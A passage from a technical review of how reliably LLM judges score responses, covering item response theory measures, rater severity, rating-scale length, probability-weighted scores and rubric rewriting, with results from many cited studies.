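Choi and colleagues tested seven LLM judges from 2024 and 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Qwen3 models and two Llama 4 models. Each judge scored the same material with four versions of a prompt: the original, one with typos in five words, one with up to three extra line breaks, and one with five verbs or adjectives replaced by synonyms. The team treated the four versions like four questions on the same test. For each judge and dimension, they estimated separate boundaries and discrimination for every version, but only one latent quality per response.

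The team calculated two measures from the fitted models. To measure prompt consistency, they grouped the responses by score under each prompt and averaged the variance of latent quality within the groups. They divided the standard deviation of the four averages by their mean. A value of 0 means the scores grouped responses equally tightly under every prompt. The team accepted values up to 0.10.

Their other measure, marginal reliability, compares the differences between responses with the uncertainty of the estimates:

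reliability = variance of the estimated qualities / (variance of the estimated qualities + average squared uncertainty).

A reliability of 0.7, the conventional minimum, means that 70% of the variance reflects differences between responses and 30% reflects uncertainty. Information is specific to one level of quality, but marginal reliability covers the whole set of responses, so reliability falls if many responses lie at levels where information is low. As a rough guide, if information were the same at every level of quality, four independent ratings with information of 1.18 each would give a reliability of about 0.83, and four with 0.07 each would give about 0.22.

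The judges scored responses from HelpSteer2, conversational replies from TopicalChat, news summaries from SummEval, and generated or edited images with a method called VIEScore. Reliability varied widely between dimensions:

| Material | Dimension | Points | Reliability across the seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness | 5 | 0.64–0.86 |
| | Correctness | 5 | 0.54–0.76 |
| | Coherence | 5 | 0.40–0.68 |
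| | Complexity | 5 | 0.77–0.89 |
| | Verbosity | 5 | 0.74–0.87 |
| TopicalChat | Understandability | 2 | 0.34–0.53 |
| | Groundedness | 2 | 0.70–0.73 |
| | Naturalness | 3 | 0.57–0.87 |
| | Coherence | 3 | 0.79–0.86 |
| | Engagingness | 3 | 0.70–0.87 |
| SummEval | Relevance | 5 | 0.83–0.93 |
| | Consistency | 5 | 0.55–0.91 |
| | Fluency | 5 | 0.81–0.92 |
| | Coherence | 5 | 0.84–0.94 |
| VIEScore | Two aspects, three image tasks | 11 | 0.80–0.96 |

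Coherence was the least reliable HelpSteer2 dimension for every judge, and no judge reached a reliability of 0.7 on it. These figures come from new ratings by LLMs, not the original human scores, although people also gave most HelpSteer2 responses the top score for coherence. For most judges, TopicalChat's understandability, which they scored as 0 or 1, was even less reliable.

A judge's prompt consistency did not always match its reliability, and no judge met both criteria on every dimension. On HelpSteer2 coherence, the prompt consistency values for the seven judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.78, all above the 0.10 limit. Qwen3-30B had an excellent value of 0.03 on understandability, but its reliability there was only 0.53, so it was consistent across prompts without separating the responses well. On the image tasks, every judge had high reliability, but prompt consistency ranged from 0.16 to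 a very poor 1.32, so how the judges separated the responses depended on the prompt.

### Changing the prompt and the scale

Choi and colleagues then changed the TopicalChat prompt to see what would improve these measures. Detailed definitions of each dimension mostly made the judges more consistent across prompts. Asking for reasoning before the score helped only some judges further. On naturalness, adding reasoning to the detailed definitions improved GPT-4o's value from 0.10 to 0.01 but worsened GPT-4o-mini's from 0.21 to 0.47.

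The team saw only marginal gains in reliability from these changes, but understandability was an exception. Its reliability rose for all seven judges, to between 0.46 and 0.67, when definitions and reasoning were used together. The scale still had two points, so part of the original problem must have been how the judges interpreted or applied the question. Groundedness, the other dimension with a two-point scale, did not benefit, and its reliability fell clearly for several judges.

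In a separate test, the team replaced the three-point scales with five-point and seven-point ones:

| Dimension | 3 points | 5 points | 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.57–0.87 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.81–0.95 |
| Coherence | 0.79–0.86 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.87–0.97 |
| Engagingness | 0.70–0.87 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.92–0.96 |

Moving from three to five points helped on all three dimensions. Seven points gave no consistent further gain, and for naturalness the lowest value fell back to 0.81.

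This test omitted understandability and groundedness, so we can't tell from it whether more points would have helped the least reliable dimension. It also doesn't explain the low reliability of HelpSteer2 coherence, which already had five points. The printed prompt for the three-point baseline contains an instruction to score naturalness, coherence and engagingness from 1 to 5, but then gives the answer range as 1 to 3. Some of the improvement may have come from removing this contradiction.

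### What low reliability can mean

Reliability can be low because the responses are nearly equal in quality, because the category boundaries lie far from the quality of most responses, or because the judge scores erratically, so low reliability alone doesn't show that a judge is bad. Even a judge that never makes a mistake can have low reliability, because each score covers a range of quality levels.

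A simple calculation shows the size of this effect. If latent quality follows a normal distribution and the judge makes no errors, reliability is the share of the variance that lies between the groups of responses with different scores. It depends only on how often the judge gives each score:

| Scores from an error-free judge | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Five points, each score for 20% of responses | 0.90 |
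| Five points, with 70% 5s, 24% 4s, 5% 3s and 1% lower | 0.63 |
| Pass/fail, 50% pass | 0.64 |
| Pass/fail, 90% pass | 0.34 |

Concentrated scores alone could thus produce values like those for HelpSteer2 coherence and TopicalChat understandability. Results on SummEval support this explanation for coherence, since the same judges reached 0.84 to 0.94 there, also on a five-point scale. The SummEval summaries came from 16 systems and may have varied more, though the prompt also differed.

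The judges' scores also agreed closely between prompts. Choi and colleagues calculated McDonald's ω, an older measure of how strongly repeated ratings vary together, and found values between 0.91 and 0.96 for HelpSteer2 coherence. If erratic scoring were the main problem, ω should have been lower, so nearly equal responses or badly placed boundaries are likelier causes, though the reliability figures can't distinguish between them.

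The two-point dimensions in TopicalChat also show that reliability does not depend only on the number of points. Groundedness was much more reliable than understandability, although both used the same kind of scale. This would be expected if nearly every reply was understandable but many ignored the fact they were supposed to use.

The groundedness values of 0.70 to 0.73 are above 0.64, the upper limit for one error-free pass/fail rating. Four prompts with slightly different boundaries can sort responses more finely than one prompt can. But the estimates may also be too high, because the graded response model treats the four ratings as independent evidence, while prompts that differ only in a few typos or synonyms are likely to produce the same mistakes.

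*Agreement Overstates Evidence* gives a formula for how much such overlap matters. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of c, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calculates the number of independent judges they are worth as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c).

If the errors under four prompts had a correlation of 0.9, the prompts would provide only as much information as 1.08 independent ratings. Different models also make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between nine LLM judges, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

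### Consistent scores can still be wrong

Scores can also be reliable without being valid, meaning that they don't reflect the intended quality. The image judges had the highest reliabilities in the experiment, at 0.80 to 0.96, but their scores correlated with human scores at only −0.25 to 0.22.

Repeating the same call to an LLM judge doesn't solve this. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 LLM judges score 2,377 student essays several times each. Each judge needed only one or two calls to reproduce its own scores well, with a dependability of at least 0.80. But averaging the calls did not bring the judges to human-level accuracy, because it didn't remove each judge's systematic errors.

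Choi and colleagues also compared the latent qualities estimated from LLM judges with those estimated from human ratings. One measure was the gap in median quality between the responses with the highest and lowest scores, which was wider for the LLM judges on nearly every dimension. They interpret the wider gap as lower sensitivity, since the judges needed a larger difference in quality before their scores changed. The gaps were relatively close for HelpSteer2 coherence, where the LLM gap was 1.03 to 1.48 times the human one.

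A further comparison used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match another. HelpSteer2 coherence had the closest match of all the dimensions, with distances of 0.15 to 0.29, despite its low reliability. This is possible because the distance doesn't depend on which response has which quality, so two raters could have identical distributions and rank the responses in opposite orders.

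The judges' coherence scores had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.39 with the human scores. These correlations are hard to interpret because a ceiling in either set of scores lowers them. A low correlation is therefore weaker evidence against a judge on a saturated dimension than on one where scores vary widely.

### Separating strict raters from weak responses

A dimension can also become saturated because its raters are lenient. Many-facet Rasch models, a related branch of item response theory, estimate the severity of each rater separately from the quality of each response. In the version that Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use, the probabilities of neighbouring scores satisfy

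log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − r − d − t_k.

Here, θ is the response's latent quality, r is the rater's severity, d is the dimension's severity, and t_k is the threshold for moving from score k − 1 to score k. This threshold differs slightly from a category boundary because it separates two neighbouring scores instead of dividing the whole scale into "k or higher" and "below k".

Suppose that θ is 1.5, d is 0 and the threshold for a 5 is 1. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1, so a 5 is 2.7 times as likely as a 4. For a strict rater with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is −0.5, so a 4 is 1.6 times as likely as a 5. Both raters are scoring the same response, and the model attributes the difference in their scores to their severity.

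Under this equation, many top scores can result from good responses, lenient raters or an easy dimension. The model can separate these explanations only if the raters' assignments overlap. HelpSteer2 could provide this overlap because several raters scored each response, but UltraFeedback can't because it used a single judge.

A rater who scores both responses in a preference pair applies the same standard to each, so the rater's severity is harmless as long as the scale has room to separate them. But if a strict rater would give two responses a 5 and a 4, a more lenient one may give both a 5, and the difference disappears. Correcting the scores for leniency afterwards can't restore it.

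LLM judges can differ greatly in severity. On a Portuguese essay exam scored from 0 to 1,000, Sunkavalli found that the judges' severities spanned 219 points. All the judges' correlations with human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. These correlations did not reflect the differences in severity, because adding the same number of points to every essay's score leaves a correlation unchanged.

Rasch models can also show whether raters use every score as intended. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine LLMs rate social media comments on ten questions about hate speech, most with five possible answers. On a well-functioning scale, each threshold between adjacent answers should be higher than the one before. The thresholds were mostly out of order on the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, which suggests that some of the answers did not mark distinct levels.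 The LLMs still agreed well with each other (chance-corrected agreement was 0.758 on violence), so high agreement between judges does not prove that a five-point scale measures five distinct levels.

Precise measurement also does not guarantee agreement with human ratings. Cong and colleagues fitted separate models to human and LLM ratings of the same 1,600 SummEval summaries. Their 17 small open-weight judges separated the summaries more reliably than the human raters did (0.948 against 0.859), but the two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The choice of raters accounted for much of the mismatch, since the rank correlation rose to 0.69 when the team used only expert raters and the larger LLMs.

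The standard models make assumptions that LLM judges may violate. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that many versions of these models treat all raters as equally consistent and each rater's severity as constant over time. A provider can change a judge's severity by updating the LLM. Severity shifted in all five of Sunkavalli's comparisons between LLM versions, by up to 133 points on the 1,000-point scale. A dataset that mixes ratings from two versions could have a ceiling effect in the ratings from only one of them.

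The graded response model gives each judge its own discrimination and boundaries, so it doesn't assume that all judges are equally consistent. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) uses it to combine several LLM judges without human labels. A rating gets more weight if the judge's discrimination is high and the response lies near one of the judge's boundaries. It gets little weight where the judge gives almost everything the same score. In principle, a strict judge could then separate good responses that all get a 5 from a lenient judge.

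Ahn tested the method on 100 random panels of five judges. Compared with plain averaging, it raised the correlation with human scores from 0.543 to 0.568 on SummEval, from 0.703 to 0.729 on TopicalChat and from 0.434 to 0.439 on translations. Most of the gain came from giving reliable judges more weight. Estimating each judge's boundaries but keeping discrimination equal across judges added only 0.008 on SummEval and nothing on TopicalChat.

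These results cover whole datasets and don't isolate the responses near the ceiling, where differences in strictness should matter most. To work near the ceiling, the method needs at least one judge whose boundary between two ratings falls among the best responses.

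## How many points a rating scale needs

Adding points to the scale is the simplest way to distinguish among the best responses, but it helps only to the extent that raters can use the extra points consistently. Raters who can't tell good responses from excellent ones have to choose between neighbouring scores more or less arbitrarily, and may choose differently on another day.

### How people use longer scales

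Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, most of them students, to rate a shop or restaurant they knew. Each person first gave it an overall rating from 0 to 100. They then rated five aspects of it, such as promptness of service, on each of eleven scales, ten with 2 to 11 points and one with 101. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the questionnaire again.

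| Points | Correlation between first and second totals | Correlation of total with overall rating | Correlation of single rating with that aspect's combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

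People repeated their answers most consistently on scales with about 7 to 10 points. Their answers were significantly less consistent on the 101-point scale than on those with 8 or 9 points, so very long scales do seem to reduce consistency. But consistency on the five-point scale did not differ significantly from that on any longer scale, and the scales did not differ significantly in how strongly they correlated with the overall rating.

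Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) made a similar recommendation of four to seven points, based on a simulation in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories*. They found little benefit beyond seven and warned that offering more points than people can tell apart may add error.

These recommendations mostly come from questionnaires, where researchers add up the answers to several questions. *In Search of the Optimal Number of Response Categories*, another simulation, used questionnaires with 5, 10 or 20 items. Adding up answers makes a coarse scale finer. Five questions with two points each allow six totals, and five questions with five points each allow 21. A single coherence score on a five-point scale has only five possible values, so five points may not be enough for it even if they are enough for a questionnaire.

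The last column of the table is closer to the single-rating case. It compares one rating of one aspect with the same person's combined rating of that aspect on all the scales. The correlation rises from 0.87 with two points to 0.95 with five, then barely changes. But the combined rating includes the single one and comes entirely from one person, so the figures show consistency more than accuracy. Preston and Colman also cite a 1991 experiment by Hancock and Klockars in which nine-point ratings matched objective measurements better than five-point ratings did.

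None of this tests a saturated dimension. In Preston and Colman's sample, a third of the people gave an overall rating above 80 and another third gave 25 or less, so the ratings covered most of the range. As the six-point scales in the previous section showed, it matters where an extra point goes. Extending the earlier calculation for an error-free judge with 70% 5s shows how much this matters on a saturated dimension:

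| Scale | Reliability | Pairs that tie |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.63 | 55% |
| Every category except the top one split in half | 0.65 | 52% |
| Only the top category split in half | 0.85 | 31% |

Adding one point at the favourable end of the scale helps far more than doubling the number of points everywhere else. But the calculation assumes that the judge can divide the top 70% of responses without mistakes, which a real rater may find hard.

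### Labels, sliders and round numbers

Labels help determine where one score ends and the next begins. Preston and Colman labelled only the ends of their scales, "very poor" and "very good", which left each person to decide what a 4 meant. The rubrics of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 describe every score. Such descriptions can help raters agree, but if the description of the top score is too easy to meet, it can create a ceiling that adding lower points will not remove.

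A slider lets the rater mark any position on a line instead of choosing from fixed points. Preston and Colman describe a 1968 experiment by Jones that compared this kind of graphic scale with two-point and seven-point scales. People found the graphic and two-point scales easier to use than the seven-point scale, but considered the two-point scale the least accurate of the three. Ease of use doesn't show that people can place the mark precisely, though, and ratings of good responses can still cluster at the top of a slider.

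People asked for a number out of 100 also often answer in multiples of five or ten. Someone who uses only multiples of ten is effectively using an 11-point scale.

### Longer scales for LLM judges

LLM judges round their scores too. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges score 15,406 UltraFeedback responses in several formats. On the 0-to-100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and between 75% and almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five.

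Counting the scores in use still overstates the precision of the scale, because a score that occurs once counts as much as one that occurs thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore also calculated the number of equally common scores that would produce the same share of ties:

effective levels = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of responses that get each score. By this measure, the 0-to-100 scale had 7.0 to 9.9 effective levels and the five-point scale had 3.3 to 4.2. The longer scale was thus two to three times as fine, not twenty times. A five-point scale with 70% 5s, as in the calculation above, has only 1.8 effective levels.

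The team also checked what happens when a developer keeps the highest-scoring response to each prompt and breaks ties at random. The ranges in this table cover the three judges:

| Format | Two random responses tie | Top score shared within a prompt | Kept response also had GPT-4's top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 40–47% | 54–62% |

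Picking a response at random would match one of GPT-4's top choices 36% of the time. The longest scale did best for every judge, but its lead over the five-point scale was only 3 to 5 percentage points. The reference was UltraFeedback's own GPT-4 scores, so these figures measure agreement with another LLM, not with people.

Kendall's τ_b, a common measure of how well two rankings agree, would have hidden this advantage because it adjusts for ties in a way that favours coarse scales. Suppose the correct order of three responses is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b but rejects c. The judge orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third. The simpler version of the statistic, τ_a, gives 2/3, while τ_b gives 0.82, even though a developer who breaks the tie at random would pick the best response only half the time. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, accept-or-reject scored higher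 than the 0-to-100 scale on τ_b (0.55 against 0.52) but much lower on τ_a (0.22 against 0.38).

Gondara and colleagues then used one judge's scores to select training examples and trained 66 small models. Selected data generally beat randomly chosen data, but no scoring format reliably beat another. Models trained on accept-or-reject data did worse on average than those trained on five-point data in all 12 comparisons. The experiment could not reliably detect differences in win rate smaller than about 3 to 5 percentage points, so a finer scale may still have a smaller benefit. The models learned to imitate single responses, so the result may not hold for preference pairs, where a tie affects both the chosen and the rejected response.

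Fewer ties are useful only if the newly separated responses end up in the right order. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, 12 judges rated the same pairs on a five-point and a ten-point scale, with GPT-4's preferences as the reference. The averages across the 12 judges are:

| Judge's scores | 1 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with GPT-4's preference | 33.8% | 43.2% |
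| Tie | 53.2% | 35.6% |
| Contradict GPT-4's preference | 13.0% | 21.2% |

The ten-point scale reduced ties by 17.6 percentage points, but contradictions rose by 8.2 points, so the extra distinctions were barely better than chance. Results varied widely between judges. For Llama 3.3 70B, agreement rose by 11.1 points and contradictions by only 4.3. For InternLM2.5 20B, both rose by more than 17 points. These are net changes, and random variation in the judges' scores between runs adds noise on either scale. Even so, the results suggest that a longer scale mainly helps judges that can already make finer distinctions.

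Comparisons with human ratings don't clearly favor one scale either. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six LLMs score 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which falls if the LLMs score higher or lower than people or rank the items differently. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0-to-5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. However, raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 4.7 on the 0-to-5 scale, so the experiment tested the range of numbers more than the number of points. The scale with the highest agreement also varied between benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, it was the 0-to-10 scale, though this result rests on only 25 items.

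*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten recent LLMs' ratings of how positive or toxic sentences were with human ratings. After conversion to a seven-point range, the LLMs' ratings differed from the human ones by an average of 0.44 points on the 0-to-1 and 0-to-100 scales and 0.55 points on the 1-to-7 and −3-to-3 scales. Much of the gap came from the −3-to-3 scale, on which the LLMs rated toxicity too high, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint.

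The finer scales also had an advantage in this test because the human ratings were averages over 10 or 15 people, and so were often fractions. If those averages were spread evenly between whole numbers, even a perfect judge limited to whole numbers would be off by 0.25 points on average. The experiment also had judges rate single sentences, many of them deliberately extreme, rather than the quality of similar responses.

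These experiments and the reliability tests of Choi and colleagues support a scale of at least five points, but they don't show that 100 points are much better. In those reliability tests, five points were more reliable than three, but seven brought no consistent further improvement. In the experiment described at the start, GPT-5 gave tied scores to 67% of pairs even on a 0-to-100 scale.

The numbers at the ends of the scale also affect how a judge uses it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score its own answers to six benchmarks and changed only the range of the scale. On a 0-to-5 scale, it gave the top score in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations, although some of the benchmarks were mathematics tests on which many answers may have been correct. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests to chatbots, the average fell from 97% of the maximum on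 the 0-to-5 scale to 93% on both the 0-to-10 and 0-to-100 scales. The longer scales spread the scores a little, but most of the ceiling effect remained.

On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, although 7.2 was the maximum. The judge gave 7.2 to 3.0% of the Arena-Hard answers when the prompt listed the allowed scores, and to 24.2% when the prompt instead included an instruction to give 7.2 to any fully correct or excellent response. This instruction made scores from different scales more comparable, as intended, but on a saturated dimension it could push even more responses to the maximum.

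### Reading the judge's probabilities

An LLM judge can also give finer scores without a longer scale. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text such as a digit, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Normally the developer sees only the score that the judge writes. A probability-weighted score uses the probabilities of the other scores as well:

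1. Ask the judge to reply with nothing but a score from 1 to 5.
2. At the point where it would write the score, read its probabilities for the tokens 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
3. Divide each probability by their sum, so that they add up to one.
4. Multiply each score by its probability and add up the results.

Suppose that a judge's most likely score is a 5 for two responses, but it is surer about one than the other:

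| | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely score | Probability-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5 | 4 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 4.9 |
| Response B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 5 | 4 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.6 |

A and B tie on whole-number scores, but A has the higher weighted score. If the developer can't see a judge's probabilities, averaging sampled scores would estimate the same quantity, but it takes many calls. With ten samples per response, the measured difference between A and B would have a standard error of 0.18, which is large compared with the true difference of 0.3.

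The graded response model gives one reason to trust the decimals, because it assumes that the probability of a 5 rises with latent quality. If the judge's discrimination is 2, a probability of 0.6 places a response 0.2 units above the boundary for a 5, while 0.9 places it 1.1 units above. The weighted score would then contain information about quality that rounding removes.

A judge can be unsure of a score for reasons unrelated to quality, such as an unfamiliar topic. In the middle of the scale, this may do little harm, because equal doubt in both directions leaves the average unchanged. A judge that gives a 3 with probability 0.5, and a 2 and a 4 with probability 0.25 each, still averages 3.0. At the top of the scale, doubt can only lower the average. On a saturated dimension, a response that is hard to judge may therefore score lower than an equally good one that is easy to judge.

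Differences between weighted scores also shrink near the ceiling. If one response has a 0.99 probability of a 5 and another has 0.999, with the remaining probability on 4, their weighted scores are 4.99 and 4.999. Under the same discrimination of 2, these responses would differ in quality by 1.2 units, more than A and B do. The scores still rank the responses in the right order, but the gap between scores no longer reliably indicates the difference in quality.

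The most direct evidence on whether the decimals track quality comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They had LLM judges rate the responses in RewardBench pairs on a nine-point scale, then looked at the pairs in which both responses had the same most likely score. GPT-4o tied 17% of pairs this way, and its weighted score favoured the better response in 72% of those ties. Llama-3.1-8B tied 35%, and its weighted score favoured the better response in 69% of them. If the decimals reflected only confidence unrelated to quality, both success rates should have been close to 50%.

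Breaking these ties accounts for nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. If a tie counts as half right, the weighted scores raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama's from 72.2% to 79.3%. Getting 72% of GPT-4o's ties right instead of 50% would alone add 3.7 percentage points, and the same calculation gives 6.7 for Llama. Lengthening the scale to 99 points reduced ties less reliably, cutting Llama's share to 24% but raising GPT-4o's to 20%. The ties that the weighted scores broke could occur anywhere on the scale, so the decimals in those scores might be less accurate among responses that all deserve a 5.

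*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) combined probability weighting with a finer scale and counted how often a judge's separate scores conflicted with its direct comparison of the same two responses. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share of conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. A tie in the scores counted as a conflict whenever the direct comparison had a winner, so breaking ties could produce much of this improvement. The drop shows only that the judge became more consistent with itself.

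Probability weighting can make some judges' scores much worse. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* compared it with whole-number scores from 1 to 10 on ten sets of preference pairs. Weighting raised average accuracy from 0.76 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.74 to 0.80 for Phi-4, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.64 for Qwen3 14B. When the judges ranked responses from 22 language models, Qwen's weighted scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the reference ranking, compared with 0.40 for its whole-number scores.

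The paper attributes this to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, so a 10 begins with the same token as a 1. A method that uses only the first token would then count some of the highest scores as the lowest. Scales that end at 9 or below avoid this problem.

### The scoring test in ActiveUltraFeedback

For their rebuilt version of UltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues adopted probability-weighted scores from 1 to 5, because the whole-number scores of strong responses were so often identical. An appendix compares four ways of scoring with the same judge, Qwen3-235B, on 60,829 pairs of responses:

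| Scoring method | Preferred response scores higher | Ties | Unreadable scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-weighted | 76.70% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Whole numbers | 75.36% | 14.7% | 275 |
| Probability-weighted, after reasoning | 73.54% | 11.3% | 120 |
| Whole numbers, after reasoning | 73.37% | 12.1% | 20,181 |

The small apparent gain from probability weighting in the top two rows is puzzling. If both percentages refer to all pairs, removing the 14.7% of ties increased the correct choices by only 1.3 percentage points, so the weighted scores must have been wrong in most of the former ties. Breaking the ties at random would have raised the whole-number result from 75.36% to about 82.7%. Given Wang, Zhang and Choi's results, it would be surprising if the decimals did so much worse than chance. The 75.36% isn't described as excluding ties, but if it does, the weighted scores were right in most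 of the former ties.

Two further tests avoid this problem because they don't rely on the same table. On RewardBench 2, a newer test of reward models, the weighted scores reached 0.744, compared with 0.698 for the most likely digit alone. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the weighted scores matched human choices more often (62.7% against 60.4%), but their rank correlation was slightly lower (0.67 against 0.70). Overall, the evidence favours weighting, though by less than the disappearance of ties might suggest.

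Reasoning has a clearer effect. When Qwen3-235B reasoned before scoring, it put practically all its probability on a single digit for every dimension of both responses in 88.4% of pairs. The weighted average was then practically the same as that digit, so the ties came back. Wang, Zhang and Choi saw a milder effect on RewardBench, where asking GPT-4o for a short explanation first reduced the average spread of its probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039 (standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1). A developer who wants useful decimals may therefore have to give up the reasoning, which could matter for dimensions such as correctness. Giving it up also made scoring about 15 times as fast for Melikidze and colleagues.

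### What an average assumes about the scale

Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not a distance. Averaging them treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but the two steps may differ in size.

Suppose response X scores 5 on helpfulness and 3 on truthfulness, while response Y scores 4 on both. Both average 4.0, but this tie depends on the choice of evenly spaced numbers for the scale as much as on the ratings. X should win if the step from 4 to 5 represents a bigger difference in quality than the step from 3 to 4, and Y should win if it represents a smaller one.

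The assumption of equal steps between scores is especially doubtful on a saturated dimension. In the earlier example with 70% 5s, average latent quality rises by 0.90 units from responses scored 3 to those scored 4, and by 1.45 units from those scored 4 to those scored 5. The top step is larger because the top category covers such a wide range. However, this result depends on latent quality being normally distributed. If responses can hardly be clearer than the rubric's description of a 5, the top step could be the smallest.

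Probability-weighted scores also rely on equal steps between points. In the example above, 4.9 ranks above 4.6 whatever the step sizes, because both responses could only score 4 or 5 and A was more likely to get the 5. But a response with a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 3 gets a weighted score of 4.2, which ranks above a certain 4. If a 3 marks a serious fault, that order may be wrong. HelpSteer2's reward models rely on equal steps too, because squared error penalizes predicting a 4 for a 5 as much as predicting a 1 for a 2.

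A developer can test how much the assumption matters by changing the numbers, for instance counting every 5 as a 4.5 or a 5.5, and checking which pairs get a different winner. The winner can change only when each response scores higher than the other on at least one dimension, so that a lead on one has to make up for a deficit on another.

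## Rewriting rubrics so that strong responses differ

Adding points to a rating scale doesn't help if the description of the top score is too easy to meet. If the top score for coherence means "clear and free of contradiction", every response that fits gets it, however many points the scale has. To separate these responses, the rubric has to require something that only some of them have.

### Three changes to a coherence rubric

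In an invented example, a visitor with no phone, map or compass asks for walking directions from a station to a museum. Four responses are clear and free of contradiction, so each scores 5 under the original rubric. The table shows their results after three different changes to the rubric.

| Response | Original score | Stricter top description | Narrower criteria met | Prompt-specific criterion |
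|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four clear steps | 5 | 4 | 0 of 2 | Met |
| B: the same four steps, reworded | 5 | 4 | 0 of 2 | Met |
| C: four clear steps, each starting on the street where the last one ended | 5 | 5 | 1 of 2 | Met |
| D: four clear steps, with compass directions and the colour of a shop front at every turn | 5 | 4 | 1 of 2 | Not met |

The stricter description reserves the 5 for directions in which each step starts where the last one ended, which separates C from the others. But if the scale still has five points, A now gets a 4, the same score as responses that contain a confusing sentence. A sixth point would avoid this. A vaguer requirement, such as "exceptionally clear", would leave judges to decide what it means, and they might score A and B differently for no good reason.

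Narrower criteria replace the single score with yes-or-no questions. Here the questions are whether each step starts where the last one ended and whether every turn has a landmark. C meets the first criterion and D meets the second, so both now score above A and B. However, counting details can reward trivial ones. D ties with C because it mentions shop-front colours, which may hardly help the visitor.

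The prompt-specific criterion requires "left" and "right" instead of compass directions, because this visitor has no compass. It identifies a weakness in D that the general rubric missed. But it would also fail a response with the instruction "head east, towards the clock tower", which is just as easy to follow. Prompt-specific criteria can have this flaw when the person writing them treats one good solution as the only one.

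### Finding criteria by comparing strong responses

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model's mistakes about the best responses do the most damage in training. They start from the formula given earlier for the best model, in which a response's probability grows with e^(r/β). Suppose rewards under the starting model are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.2. The trained model then gives about 40% of its probability to responses with rewards in the top tenth, and 0.4% to those in the bottom tenth. If the reward model orders the top tenth wrongly, training will strongly favour the wrong responses.

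The theorem assumes that the faulty rewards have the same overall distribution as the true ones, so it covers wrong orderings but not ties. A tie is less harmful than a wrong ordering because it doesn't favour the worse response, but it also doesn't train the model to produce an excellent response over a good one.

To find criteria that separate such responses, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a checklist for each prompt, with each item weighted from 1 to 3. They then showed the model two strong responses and asked it to turn the differences between them into new or sharper criteria. In the iterative version, they rescored all candidate responses after each round and compared the new top two. For one medical prompt, two responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met.

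The team used these checklists to train Qwen3-8B-Base. The "good" responses for comparison came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with other strong models added in the last row:

| Checklist | Agreement with GPT-4.1 on stronger pairs | Agreement on weaker pairs | Win rate on health prompts | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 0.300 |
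| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 0.316 |
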